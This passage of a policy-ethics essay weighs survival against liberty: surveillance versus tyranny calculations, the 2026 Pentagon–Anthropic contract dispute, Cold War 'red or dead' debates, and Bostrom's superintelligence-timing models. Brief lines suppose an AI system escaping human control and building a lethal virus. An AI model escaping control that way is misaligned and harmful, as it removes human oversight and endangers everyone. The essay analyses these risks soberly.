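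The argument about calm times also depends on the doubtful prediction that a careful surveillance system would prevent a worse one. It might instead provide the cameras, data and trained staff that a later government would need to create the worse one quickly. An early start is more likely to prevent the worse system in countries where courts have successfully ordered governments to end surveillance programmes than in countries where courts have never done so.

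### The tyranny calculation

Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the dangers from new technology, and a worldwide surveillance system would raise this to 98%. The system might also become a permanent tyranny. Let a free future be worth 1 and extinction 0. Let *q* be the chance of permanent tyranny if humanity survives under the system, and *v* the value of that tyranny. The expected value is 0.90 without the system, and with it

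0.98 × (1 − *q* + *qv*).

The system is therefore worth building only if

*q*(1 − *v*) < 1 − 0.90/0.98 ≈ 0.082.

This is the previous section's break-even formula with the certain loss *L* replaced by an expected loss, which is the chance of tyranny times how much worse tyranny is than freedom.

| Value of the permanent tyranny | Chance of tyranny must be below |
|---|---|
| Half as good as a free future | 16.3% |
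| A fifth as good | 10.2% |
| Worth nothing | 8.2% |
| As bad as a free future is good | 4.1% |

The answer depends little on how bad the tyranny would be. Whether a future under tyranny is worth nothing or a fifth as much as a free one, the system is not worth adopting if the chance of tyranny is much above 10%. Two people who disagree sharply about how bad life under tyranny would be may therefore still agree about the policy, as long as neither thinks it would be nearly as good as freedom.

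How well the surveillance works matters more. If it raised the chance of survival only to 94%, the highest acceptable risk of a worthless tyranny would fall from 8.2% to 4.3%. A less effective system could be just as dangerous to liberty, because a government may be able to catch its critics even if it can't catch a careful terrorist.

The calculation so far assumes there is no risk of tyranny without the system, which makes doing nothing look better than it is. Suppose there is already a 5% chance of a worthless permanent tyranny if humanity survives without the system. The expected value of doing nothing is then 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the system is worthwhile as long as its own chance of tyranny is below 12.8%. If Bostrom is right that a careful system could prevent a worse one, its chance of tyranny might even be lower than 5%, well below that threshold.

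It also matters whether the tyranny could end. If the system had a 30% chance of becoming tyrannical but only a fifth of such tyrannies would be permanent, *q* would be 6%, which is below the limit. The temporary tyrannies would still do terrible harm to the people living under them. The formula omits this harm because it is tiny compared with the value of the whole future, but someone who cares mainly about the next few generations should include it, and might then reject the system.

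The answer depends on which rule for prioritising survival is used. Under a rule that considers only extinction, the system is better because 98% exceeds 90%, even if permanent tyranny is certain. Under maxipok, permanent tyranny also counts as an existential catastrophe, so the comparison is between 0.98 × (1 − *q*) and 0.90, and the system is worse if *q* is above 8.2%.

Maxipok gives the right answer when the tyranny is worth nothing, but a wrong one in some other cases. If *q* is 9% and the tyranny is worth a fifth of a free future, the system's expected value is 0.909, slightly better than 0.90 without it, but a government following maxipok would reject it. If *q* is 6% and the tyranny is as bad as a free future is good, the expected value is only 0.862, but the government would accept it. Both mistakes are smaller than accepting certain tyranny, so a government that wants a simple rule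 for surveillance is much safer with maxipok than with a rule that considers only extinction.

Nobody can measure *q*. Caplan's 5% is the closest published estimate, but it is for a totalitarian regime that arises by any route and lasts at least a thousand years. The chance for a particular system would depend on who controlled it and whether anyone could make them obey its limits.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

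A 2026 dispute between the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic shows how hard agreeing on such limits can be. Anthropic's contracts allowed national security work with its AI, Claude, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department in January to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, three days to accept a similar term, and the company refused.

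On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic went to court in Washington and in California.

The department denied wanting to do what the company had prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying it "has no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. On this account, the disagreement was about who sets the limits. But Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security.

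A promise to obey the law protects people only as far as the law does. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology describe how much data the department and other agencies already collect, and the dangers of applying AI tools to it (ACLU and CDT, 2026). Human analysts can study only a small part of such collections, which has limited what governments can do with them. AI could remove that limit without any new cameras, and perhaps without any change in the law. Bostrom writes that a society could end up with something like the Panopticon through gradual drift of this kind, or through a crash programme after a frightening discovery.

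The courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge in California held that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled for the government by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the appeals court found "ample support" for the department's decision. Krumins and Ligon (2026) explain in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the majority considered it the Secretary's responsibility to balance the risks of new technology.

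The government's side has a serious case. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the department, says that a supplier can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, argues in its statement that the people most accountable to the public should set the terms of war, not profit-seeking companies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's work gives this some support, since a company chief who could decide which orders the army's AI obeyed would hold a dangerous amount of power. But an openly stated refusal to assist with mass surveillance is very different from a hidden loyalty. It is also close to the kind of rule the three researchers want AI systems to follow, if it applies to the company's own leaders too.

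On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

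The dispute shows that a government may resist binding limits even on uses it says it doesn't want, and without any threat of extinction to justify its position. It doesn't show that the department is carrying out mass surveillance with AI, and it concerns one country's contracts, not a worldwide safety system. A company's refusal is a weak safeguard if the government can turn to another supplier. Anyone who proposes a surveillance system with a low value of *q* therefore needs limits that legislators have written into law and that courts are willing to enforce against the officials who run the system.

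## How the nuclear age argued about survival and freedom

People argued over a similar choice during the Cold War. After the United States and the Soviet Union tested hydrogen bombs in the 1950s, many feared that a nuclear war could kill everyone. Some in the West thought it would be better to submit to Soviet rule than to fight such a war. Their critics summed up this view as "better red than dead", and some of them preferred the reverse, "better dead than red".

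### Russell's case for survival

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell helped launch the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in 1958. According to *The Quick and the Dead*, a Worldview editorial from that May, the campaign held that nuclear annihilation was certain if the situation continued much longer, and that the West therefore had to be willing to risk temporary Soviet dominance. Christianity Today's *Nuclear Threat and Soviet Russia* cites a Time magazine report that Russell thought nuclear disarmament would probably bring Communist domination but preferred this to nuclear war.

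Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, discussed Patrick Henry, the American revolutionary who demanded liberty or death. Henry's death might have helped other people win their liberty, but deaths in a nuclear war could not, because the war might end the species, leave a few bands of plunderers, or at best produce harsh governments that rationed every necessity. Even Herman Kahn, a strategist who defended nuclear war in some circumstances, expected "disaster socialism" afterwards. If these predictions were right, even someone who valued liberty above life had no reason to fight a nuclear war.

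Russell also argued that tyranny, unlike extinction, eventually ends. People had reformed or swept away many dreadful tyrannies before, so he thought later generations could improve Communism, however bad it was. This is the argument for keeping options open, and its strength depends on how likely the tyranny is to end.

Russell also had an objection that applied however long Soviet rule might last. A nuclear war would kill huge numbers of people in India and Africa who wanted no part in the quarrel, and he argued that a country's right to defend its own form of government could not include killing them. The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter* quotes an earlier book in which Russell admitted that abstract argument could hardly refute someone who preferred no world to a Communist one. He asked what right such a person had to impose this preference on everyone else "by the infliction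 of the death penalty upon all of them".

Russell did not put survival above liberty in every case. In *The nature of liberal civilization* (Hook and Russell, 1985), a BBC discussion recorded in 1953, he and Hook agreed that preserving some liberty was worth real risks, though they were talking about Communists in government jobs. As late as 1948, according to Time's *Billets Doux from Bertie*, Russell said that anything was better than submitting to Communist dictatorship. In the same period he was willing to threaten the Soviet Union with war to bring atomic weapons under international control. He later explained that his aim had always been to prevent a war in which both sides could cause worldwide disaster. Once the Soviet Union had its own bombs, threatening war might cause that disaster. The Harvard Crimson found no passage in his 1959 book on nuclear war that advocated surrender.

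### Kennan's position

George Kennan, a former American ambassador to Moscow, told the New York Times Magazine that it was better to be "Red than dead", according to *Civil Defense*. He doubted that victory and defeat meant much in a modern war between great powers. "To my mind the defeat is war itself," he wrote, in a passage that *On Absolute Morality* quotes.

Two decades later, Kennan (1982), in *The naivete of nuclear rivalry*, called the slogan facile, because nobody in Europe faced such a choice. He still held that no issue between the United States and the Soviet Union could be worth a nuclear war. He wanted America to negotiate deep cuts and promise never to use nuclear weapons first. But he did not want it to disarm alone, and he accepted that it might have to keep some weapons as a deterrent while others had them.

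It is much easier to say that nothing is worth a catastrophe than to say that nothing is worth a small chance of one. Kennan thought nothing could be worth a nuclear war, but he accepted a policy that carried some risk of one. A strict lexical rule would allow that only if disarming unilaterally would not have made war less likely, and he did not argue this.

### Hook's reply

The American philosopher Sidney Hook debated Russell in the New Leader magazine in 1958 and restated his case in a 1962 Partisan Review symposium, *The Cold War and the West*. Hook (1962) called it "patently absurd" to think that the West could only fight a nuclear war or surrender, since it was doing neither. He thought the balance of terror might last until both sides agreed to disarm under inspection. He rejected preventive war and wanted the West to hold out until people in the Communist countries won their own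 freedom.

He also denied that surrender would make anyone safe. He argued that Communist China might one day have nuclear weapons and use them against the Soviet Union, in which case the West could end up "both Red and Dead". This became more plausible when China tested its first bomb in 1964 and fought Soviet troops on their border in 1969.

Hook argued that promising to disarm regardless of what the Soviet Union did would increase the danger, because it would encourage Moscow to refuse inspections and overrun the free world. Once Moscow had a nuclear monopoly, it could order a community to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed. Anyone who had supported disarmament to save lives would then have the same reason to give up the fighters. Bazelon (1963) recalled Hook pointing out to Russell that the Russians could demand any individual, even Hook himself. This had frightened Bazelon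 at first, but he now offered to go in Hook's place.

A government that gave survival lexical priority would seem vulnerable to this kind of blackmail. Suppose a group threatens to release a deadly AI unless it gets control of a province, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that it can and will do so. A government that considered only this threat would have to give up the province, and then another when the next group made the same threat. But if giving in would attract many more threats, a policy of refusing might make extinction less likely overall, and the lexical rule would then require the government to refuse. Hook's argument therefore works best against governments that consider each threat separately. Even a government with a firm policy of refusing would struggle to convince blackmailers that it would still refuse if a threat looked real.

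Much of Hook's disagreement with Russell was about facts. Hook called it "the sheerest dogmatism" to predict that a nuclear war would destroy all life, and he was convinced that no such war would happen if the West was prepared to fight one. A person who shared Russell's values but agreed with Hook on these two points would also have supported deterrence.

Hook and Russell also disagreed about values. Some of Hook's opponents said that right and wrong would mean nothing if nobody survived. Hook replied that, by this reasoning, passengers on a sinking ship could behave like beasts in the rush to the lifeboats as soon as all seemed lost. He was right, but his reply also supports Russell, because if moral rules still apply when nobody will survive, so does the rule against killing people in neutral countries. Hook added that surrender would mock those who died fighting Hitler. But they died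 so that others could be free, and a war without survivors could not achieve that.

Few people openly preferred extinction. H. H. Lippincott, a retired navy chaplain, came close in Christianity Today. He thought that if all consciousness was about to disappear, it was nobler to "go out" like moral men than as voluntary slaves. The editor Irving Kristol asked whether having no world at all might ever be better than having some kinds of world. The journal Worldview answered that it never could be, because people may choose death only for themselves, and only so that others can live. That answer is too strong if the alternative is endless misery for everyone, but it is a good reply to anyone who would have chosen extinction over Soviet rule as it was in 1958.

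### Arendt and Jaspers on the two dangers

Other contributors to the symposium rejected both slogans. The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1962) compared choosing between them to trying to square the circle. She thought people who said "better dead than red" had forgotten the difference between risking one's own life for freedom and for posterity, and risking the existence of the human species. She also traced the idea to an ancient belief that slaves were not human, which she thought nobody still held. She said that "better red than dead" meant signing one's own death sentence before anyone had passed it.

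Arendt suspected that neither side accepted the choice between death and submission. Those who preferred death expected civilisation to survive the war, and those who preferred submission expected slavery to be bearable. She called this "reckless optimism on both sides". Opponents of a halt to AI may be making the same mistake by assuming that AI won't kill anyone, and supporters may be making it by assuming that the monitoring will stay mild. Each could check by asking what they would choose if the risk of extinction were 20% and the monitoring were certain to be permanent.

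Irving Howe, a literary critic, accepted that the extreme choice might come one day, but saw no point in making it while other courses were still open. Another contributor to *The Cold War and the West* wanted to balance the risk of nuclear war against the risk of Communist expansion, which would remain even if reducing the risk of war took top priority. The same contributor thought the arms race might soon become so dangerous that the West could make war less likely only by accepting more risk of Communist expansion. Choosing how much of one risk to accept in order to reduce the other is closer to what governments decide than either slogan is.

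In *The Future of Mankind*, published in English in 1961, the German philosopher Karl Jaspers gave similar weight to the danger that the bomb would end human life and the danger that totalitarian rule would end the freedom that made it worth living. His premise, quoted in Time's *Fate Is Not Blind* (1961), was that "No situation is absolutely hopeless". *Nuclear existentialism* (Bousquet, 2024) explains that Jaspers hoped an enlightened fear of the bomb would push people towards a new kind of freedom. He didn't think clever policy alone could remove the danger, so he called for a change of heart.

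Like Jonas's rule about existence and essence, this gives a government no way to choose if it can protect only one of the two. Bousquet also questions the reliance on fear. Frightened people might demand disarmament, but they might equally demand more weapons or a ruler who promises to keep them safe.

### Rawls on the priority of liberty

John Rawls put liberty at the top of a lexical ranking in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His basic liberties include voting, free speech, freedom of conscience and protection from arbitrary arrest. They take priority over economic gains, so no increase in wealth could justify taking away people's votes. A government may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty. For example, rules of debate restrict when people may speak so that they can have a useful discussion. Rawls meant this priority for societies where people can exercise these liberties effectively,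 and he accepted that poorer or less stable ones might need exceptions.

This seems to be the opposite of putting survival first, but extinction would end everyone's liberty, so a government could defend a restriction that prevents extinction as being for the sake of liberty. If we can measure and add up liberty, the break-even formula from the discussion of lock-in applies to it. Permanent monitoring that raised the chance of survival from 95% to 98% would increase expected liberty if it took away less than about 3% of people's liberty.

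Rawls did not add up liberty like this, but anyone who applies his rule to extinction needs some way to compare a small, certain loss of liberty with a small chance of losing all of it. Under his ranking, a government could not suppress free speech to get richer from AI, but the ranking does not settle how much free speech to give up to lower the risk of extinction.

Rawls's standard of evidence may be more useful. He would let a government limit freedom of conscience only if it reasonably expected damage to public order, based on evidence and reasoning that everyone could accept. Forecasts of extinction from AI that range from under 0.01% to 99.99% hardly meet that standard, but a repeatable test in which a particular model helped to design a lethal virus might meet it.

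### Walzer's supreme emergency

Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that armies must normally respect the rights of innocent people, including civilians' right not to be attacked. He thought a government could override these rights only in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger has to be both imminent and extreme.

Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities. He thought it could be defended early in the war, when Britain was fighting almost alone, a Nazi victory seemed close and bombers were Britain's only means of striking back. When the Allies bombed Dresden in 1945, Germany was nearly beaten and this defense no longer applied. He also thought that leaders who kill innocent people bear guilt for it even in a real emergency.

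The table applies his two tests to these cases and to some possible dangers from AI.

| Situation | Is the danger extreme? | Is it imminent? | Supreme emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi victory, seen from Britain in 1940 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nazi victory, seen from Britain in 1945 | Yes | No | No |
| A 5% chance that AI causes extinction at some point this century | Yes | No | No |
| An AI system beyond anyone's control is making a virus that could kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
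| A foreign company is about to release a better commercial model | No | Yes | No |

Extinction easily passes the test of extremity, but most forecasts of it fail the test of imminence. The imminence test works well for an invading army, because defenders can still act when the army is close. With AI, the last chance to prevent a disaster might come before anyone trains the dangerous system. A government could therefore treat a danger as imminent when the last chance to prevent it is near. This change is sensible, but it would let officials declare an emergency before every new model, since nobody could prove that another chance would come.

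Emergencies also have to end. Britain's lasted only a few years, but people will not forget how to build dangerous AI. Walzer saw a similar problem in nuclear deterrence, which he thought had made supreme emergency permanent. He considered threatening millions of civilians immoral, and defended it only as necessary until people found an alternative. His theory therefore supports shutting down one dangerous project much better than it supports monitoring everybody indefinitely.

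Walzer designed his tests for acts as serious as killing civilians, so not every safety measure has to pass them. A government that inspects a large data centre violates no comparable right. It can justify the inspection as it justifies inspecting a nuclear power station, without claiming an emergency.

### What the end of the Cold War proves

Hook's predictions came true. The superpowers deterred each other for about forty years without a nuclear war, signed several arms-control treaties, and never had to choose between war and surrender. Communist rule in Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989 and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, much as he had hoped.

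Forty years without a nuclear war is only weak evidence that Hook judged the risk correctly. If the chance of war was 0.1% a year, the world had a 96% chance of getting through those years without one. At 1% a year it had a 67% chance, and at 2% a 45% chance. Someone who began by thinking 0.1% and 2% equally likely should now give the lower figure a probability of about 68%. Even this evidence needs caution, because if a war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it against Hook.

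The world also came close to nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, in the same year as the symposium, President Kennedy thought the chance of war was between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false, where a different officer might have reported an attack.

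Suppose the risk of war was 1% a year, a war would have killed everyone, and surrender would have raised the chance of survival from 67% to 95%. By the break-even formula for permanent losses, surrender was worthwhile if it permanently destroyed less than about 30% of the future's value (1 − 0.67/0.95). Russell expected later generations to improve or remove the resulting tyranny, so he would have put the permanent loss far below 30%. Hook would have rejected the figures, because he thought the risk of war was low and surrender would not reduce it much.

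Hook wrote that a strong, free society outside the Soviet Union would always unsettle Soviet rulers, and Caplan later argued much the same. A Soviet world government would have had no free society outside it, so the Soviet collapse did not prove that Russell was right about tyrannies.

### Where AI differs

Nuclear deterrence depended on conditions that may not hold for AI. Only a few governments had nuclear weapons, each superpower could strike back after an attack, and the leaders on both sides wanted to live. Many companies and states are now developing AI, and the number able to build a dangerous system may grow. Threats of retaliation can't reliably stop a company from causing a disaster by accident, and threats against the country that built an AI system might not deter the system if it escaped human control.

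The balance between AI rivals is also less stable than the nuclear balance was. Once each superpower could destroy the other in a second strike, a thousand extra warheads made little difference. But a lead in AI might keep growing, or let one country disable another's defences. Governments that fear that a rival will win the AI race may therefore be less willing to wait than the superpowers were.

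Nuclear weapons were also a more visible danger than AI. People had seen what happened to Hiroshima, and governments could measure the results of their tests. Russell and Hook disagreed about whether a nuclear war would kill everyone, but they agreed that the bombs would work. With AI, experts disagree about whether the most dangerous systems are possible and whether developers will be able to control them. Limits are harder to agree on when each side can more easily choose the estimate that suits it.

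Russell's argument that tyrannies end is weaker for a regime that could use AI to police its subjects and solve its succession problem. Hook's case for holding out is also weaker, because nothing like mutual deterrence has been shown to prevent an AI accident. Howe's advice to look for other options is therefore more important, and one such option is to inspect only the largest data centres. But the nuclear superpowers were able to negotiate for decades while the balance between them held. If AI developers keep releasing more capable systems during the talks, the danger may grow faster than governments can agree on how to limit it.

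## What people alive today stand to gain or lose, and who decides for them

Waiting for governments to agree on limits could also harm people alive today. About 170,000 die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and a superintelligence might find cures that would save many of them. On a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, these deaths matter a great deal, while the loss of billions of years of possible human history doesn't count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom concludes that people who hold this view should want a superintelligence far sooner than his earlier work on existential risk would suggest.

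### Life expectancy with and without superintelligence

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it instead to risky surgery for severe heart disease, where the patient might die on the operating table but will die before long without the operation. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

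His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

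(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives and made them no better, the limit would be 33%, far above the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

The 97% figure is mainly a result of comparing average lifespans, rather than a recommendation. At a 96% risk, everyone would almost certainly die at once, but the remaining 4% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 56 years, more than the 40 expected without superintelligence. Few people would accept that gamble with their own lives. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, Bostrom wrote that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" on the basis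 of this model.

### How long to wait for safer AI

Governments could also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's next model, the risk falls by a fixed fraction each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. The best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this is negative. Here *p* is the risk today, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* measures how fast safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105.

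Suppose launching the AI today carries a 20% risk of extinction, and that risk falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and each of them loses an 80% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of about two points. The gain and the loss almost cancel out, so the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting a year gains five points and loses about 1.25, so it is worth waiting more than nine years. If it starts at 5%, waiting a year gains half a point and loses more than two, so people should want the launch immediately.

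The table gives Bostrom's best delays when the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row adds an assumption to the one above it.

| Assumptions | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only length of life counts | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| Later years count 3% less per year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.4 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 12.8 years |
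| Extra years matter less in a long life | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years |

Discounting makes people more patient because the centuries they might gain count for less. It affects the choice between launching now and never launching much more than the table suggests. With a 3% discount rate, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years today and 1,400 are worth only about 33, so by Bostrom's formulas the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on people caring as much about a year of life a thousand years from now as about next year.

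The speed of safety research matters in a less obvious way. If the risk starts at 50% and only length of life counts, people should launch immediately when the risk falls by 1% a year, because waiting achieves so little. At 10% a year they should wait 9.4 years, and at 90% a year only 1.7, because the work is soon done. Waits of several decades make sense only if the risk is very high and progress is slow. At a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best delay is about 31 years. (Bostrom's table has 14.3, a misprint that a commenter found by running the model again.)

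The best launch date can still carry a large risk of killing everyone. Under the assumptions in the last row of the table, if the risk starts at 50%, the best choice is to wait 8.4 years and launch when it has fallen to 20.6%. If it starts at 95%, the risk at launch is 21.6%. Waiting longer would make the launch safer, but too many of the people the model counts would die before the launch.

### A pause just before the launch

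In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research will speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. After that it falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for another year, before progress slows again. The best pause between building the system and launching it is about four months if today's risk is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and three years if it is 80%.

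Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then be ready to stop before using it widely. In this scenario, if they could choose how quickly to reach AGI and today's risk were 20%, the best launch date would be only 1.3 years from now.

The burst of safety progress is plausible, but the advice to hurry depends on assumed rates. It also depends on the developer stopping just when launching would be most profitable. If the developer didn't stop, hurrying would only bring forward a more dangerous launch.

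Another model adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Such tests can identify very risky systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. In the scenario above, with the initial risk unknown, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% and lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years. Bostrom stresses that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

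He is warier of other kinds of pause. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends when a rival catches up, but he thinks the current lead is only a few months. He worries that a government moratorium might exempt military projects, and that an international ban might never end or might need an enforcement system that drifts towards totalitarianism. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the ban, lifting it could cause a sudden and more dangerous jump in capability.

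A commenter on LessWrong objected that most of these describe failed pauses. That is a fair reply to the worries about secret projects and military exemptions, which a better agreement could address. But it doesn't answer the worry about permanence, because a more effective worldwide ban leaves fewer places where anyone could restart the work.

### Bostrom's limits and his earlier work

Bostrom says that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who might live in the future, for later work. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. In the LessWrong discussion, he said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it might deserve some seats in a "moral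 parliament", in which several moral theories share influence over a decision, and that it is useful to work out what each theory implies.

The two views lead to very different conclusions about a long halt. Suppose a twenty-year halt lowers the risk from 5% to 4%. In Bostrom's simple model, launching now gives the average person 0.95 × 1,400 = 1,330 more years. About 39% of the people alive today would die during the halt, so the average with a halt is only about 830 years. In *Astronomical Waste*, by contrast, Bostrom calculated that a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

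Bostrom hasn't contradicted himself, since his 2003 essay already noted that people who count only existing lives have a stronger reason to hurry. His emphasis has changed, though, which worries some of his old admirers. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom one of the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, but finds the new paper reckless. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and postpone the impersonal one, since policymakers may remember the conclusion and forget the conditions. Bostrom admitted on LessWrong that people might quote the conclusion without the conditions.

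### Children, continuity and a longer life

Häggström's other objection is that the models count only the length and quality of existing people's lives, but people also care what happens after they die. Häggström cares about future generations, and he expects that most people would be appalled by the offer of a thousand-year life in return for accepting even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. He has no survey to support this, though it is easy to believe. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar point on LessWrong, writing that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and may even want to live in a world they can understand.

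Bostrom does discuss love for other people, but he thinks the wishes it gives rise to roughly cancel out. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait, while they might want an earlier one for hers. That seems right for relatives who are already alive, but no opposing wish cancels the wish for humanity to continue. If Scheffler is right that people would lose heart on learning that the world would end after their deaths, extinction would harm them in a way that the models leave out. Bostrom accepted on LessWrong that a full analysis would have to account for the wish for the world not to end.

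People disagree about how strong that wish is. One commenter argued that people show little concern for the distant future, since they are having fewer children and keep burning cheap fossil fuels. The commenter also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked directly, did not find extinction uniquely bad. Others pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead, and that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if nobody alive suffered from it.

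Even a modest concern for the future makes a big difference to the best launch date. A commenter reran Bostrom's basic model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, purely self-interested people do best by waiting eight months, which gives them 1,120 expected years of life. If they accept 1,008 years, they can wait eleven years, which reduces the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. This is probably the most useful reply, because it accepts all of Bostrom's other assumptions.

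Another objection was that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on immortality. Suppose an eighteenth-century alchemist had an elixir with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing them all. Taking it would have given each person an expected 70 years of life, more than anyone then had left. Yet we can be glad that nobody took the gamble, because everyone born since would probably never have existed. Bostrom could reply that no alchemist had good evidence for a 5% chance, but the example still shows how much a purely person-affecting view lets one generation risk.

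### How much depends on life extension

Person-affecting reasoning doesn't have to favour speed. Jones, and Shulman and Thornley, also counted mainly people alive today, and they concluded that governments should spend far more on safety. Their results fit with Bostrom's, because research that reduces the risk without delaying the launch is valuable in his models too. The disagreement is over whether to delay, and the answer depends almost entirely on whether superintelligence would greatly lengthen people's lives.

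If superintelligence didn't lengthen lives at all, launching it now at a 5% risk would give the average person 0.95 × 40 = 38 more years, and the twenty-year halt would raise this to about 39. The halt would therefore give people about one more year each in that case, but they would lose 500 years each if the launch led to 1,400-year lives.

Bostrom also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. One commenter asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got it. Average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours. If one person in a hundred got it, the average would rise from 40 years to 53.6, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 25%. Expensive treatments usually become cheaper, and a superintelligence might speed that up, but an AI company or government that controlled the treatment could choose who received it.

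Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. In one of his scenarios, the best pause at a 50% risk would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3 if today's death rate fell to the level he expects from superintelligence.

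Another commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models safety progress in great detail. Bostrom answered that progress on ageing has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. That would be a reason to pause as late as possible. He gave no estimate, and without one a government can't use the models to decide whether to wait for superintelligence or to pay for research on ageing and wait much longer.

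The models also include only two outcomes, a long life or a quick death. Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worried about a third, in which the AI obeys a few powerful people who keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Very long lives would then make things worse. Suppose a launch has a 70% chance of giving people 1,400 good years, a 5% chance of killing them, and a 25% chance of giving them 1,400 years as bad as the good ones are good. The expected value is 0.45 × 1,400 = 630 good years, less than half the 1,330 expected if the 5% risk of death were the only danger. That is still more than the 40 years expected without a launch. But with a 50% chance of servitude and a 45% chance of a good life, the expected value would be negative, which is worse than dying at once.

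### Consent to a shared risk

People alive today don't all have the same interest in launching AI early. By Bostrom's formula, if the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait only about four months, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait almost thirteen years. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose.

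Many economists and philosophers give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom argues that this makes the best launch date earlier, because poor people tend to die sooner. The same weighting would make the date later if a life were complete at about seventy, since an early launch would then mostly put young people at risk for the sake of years after seventy, which would matter little. Bostrom rejects the idea that a life is complete at that age, partly because of a study of hospital patients over 80. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most a month of their last year of life in exchange for excellent health.

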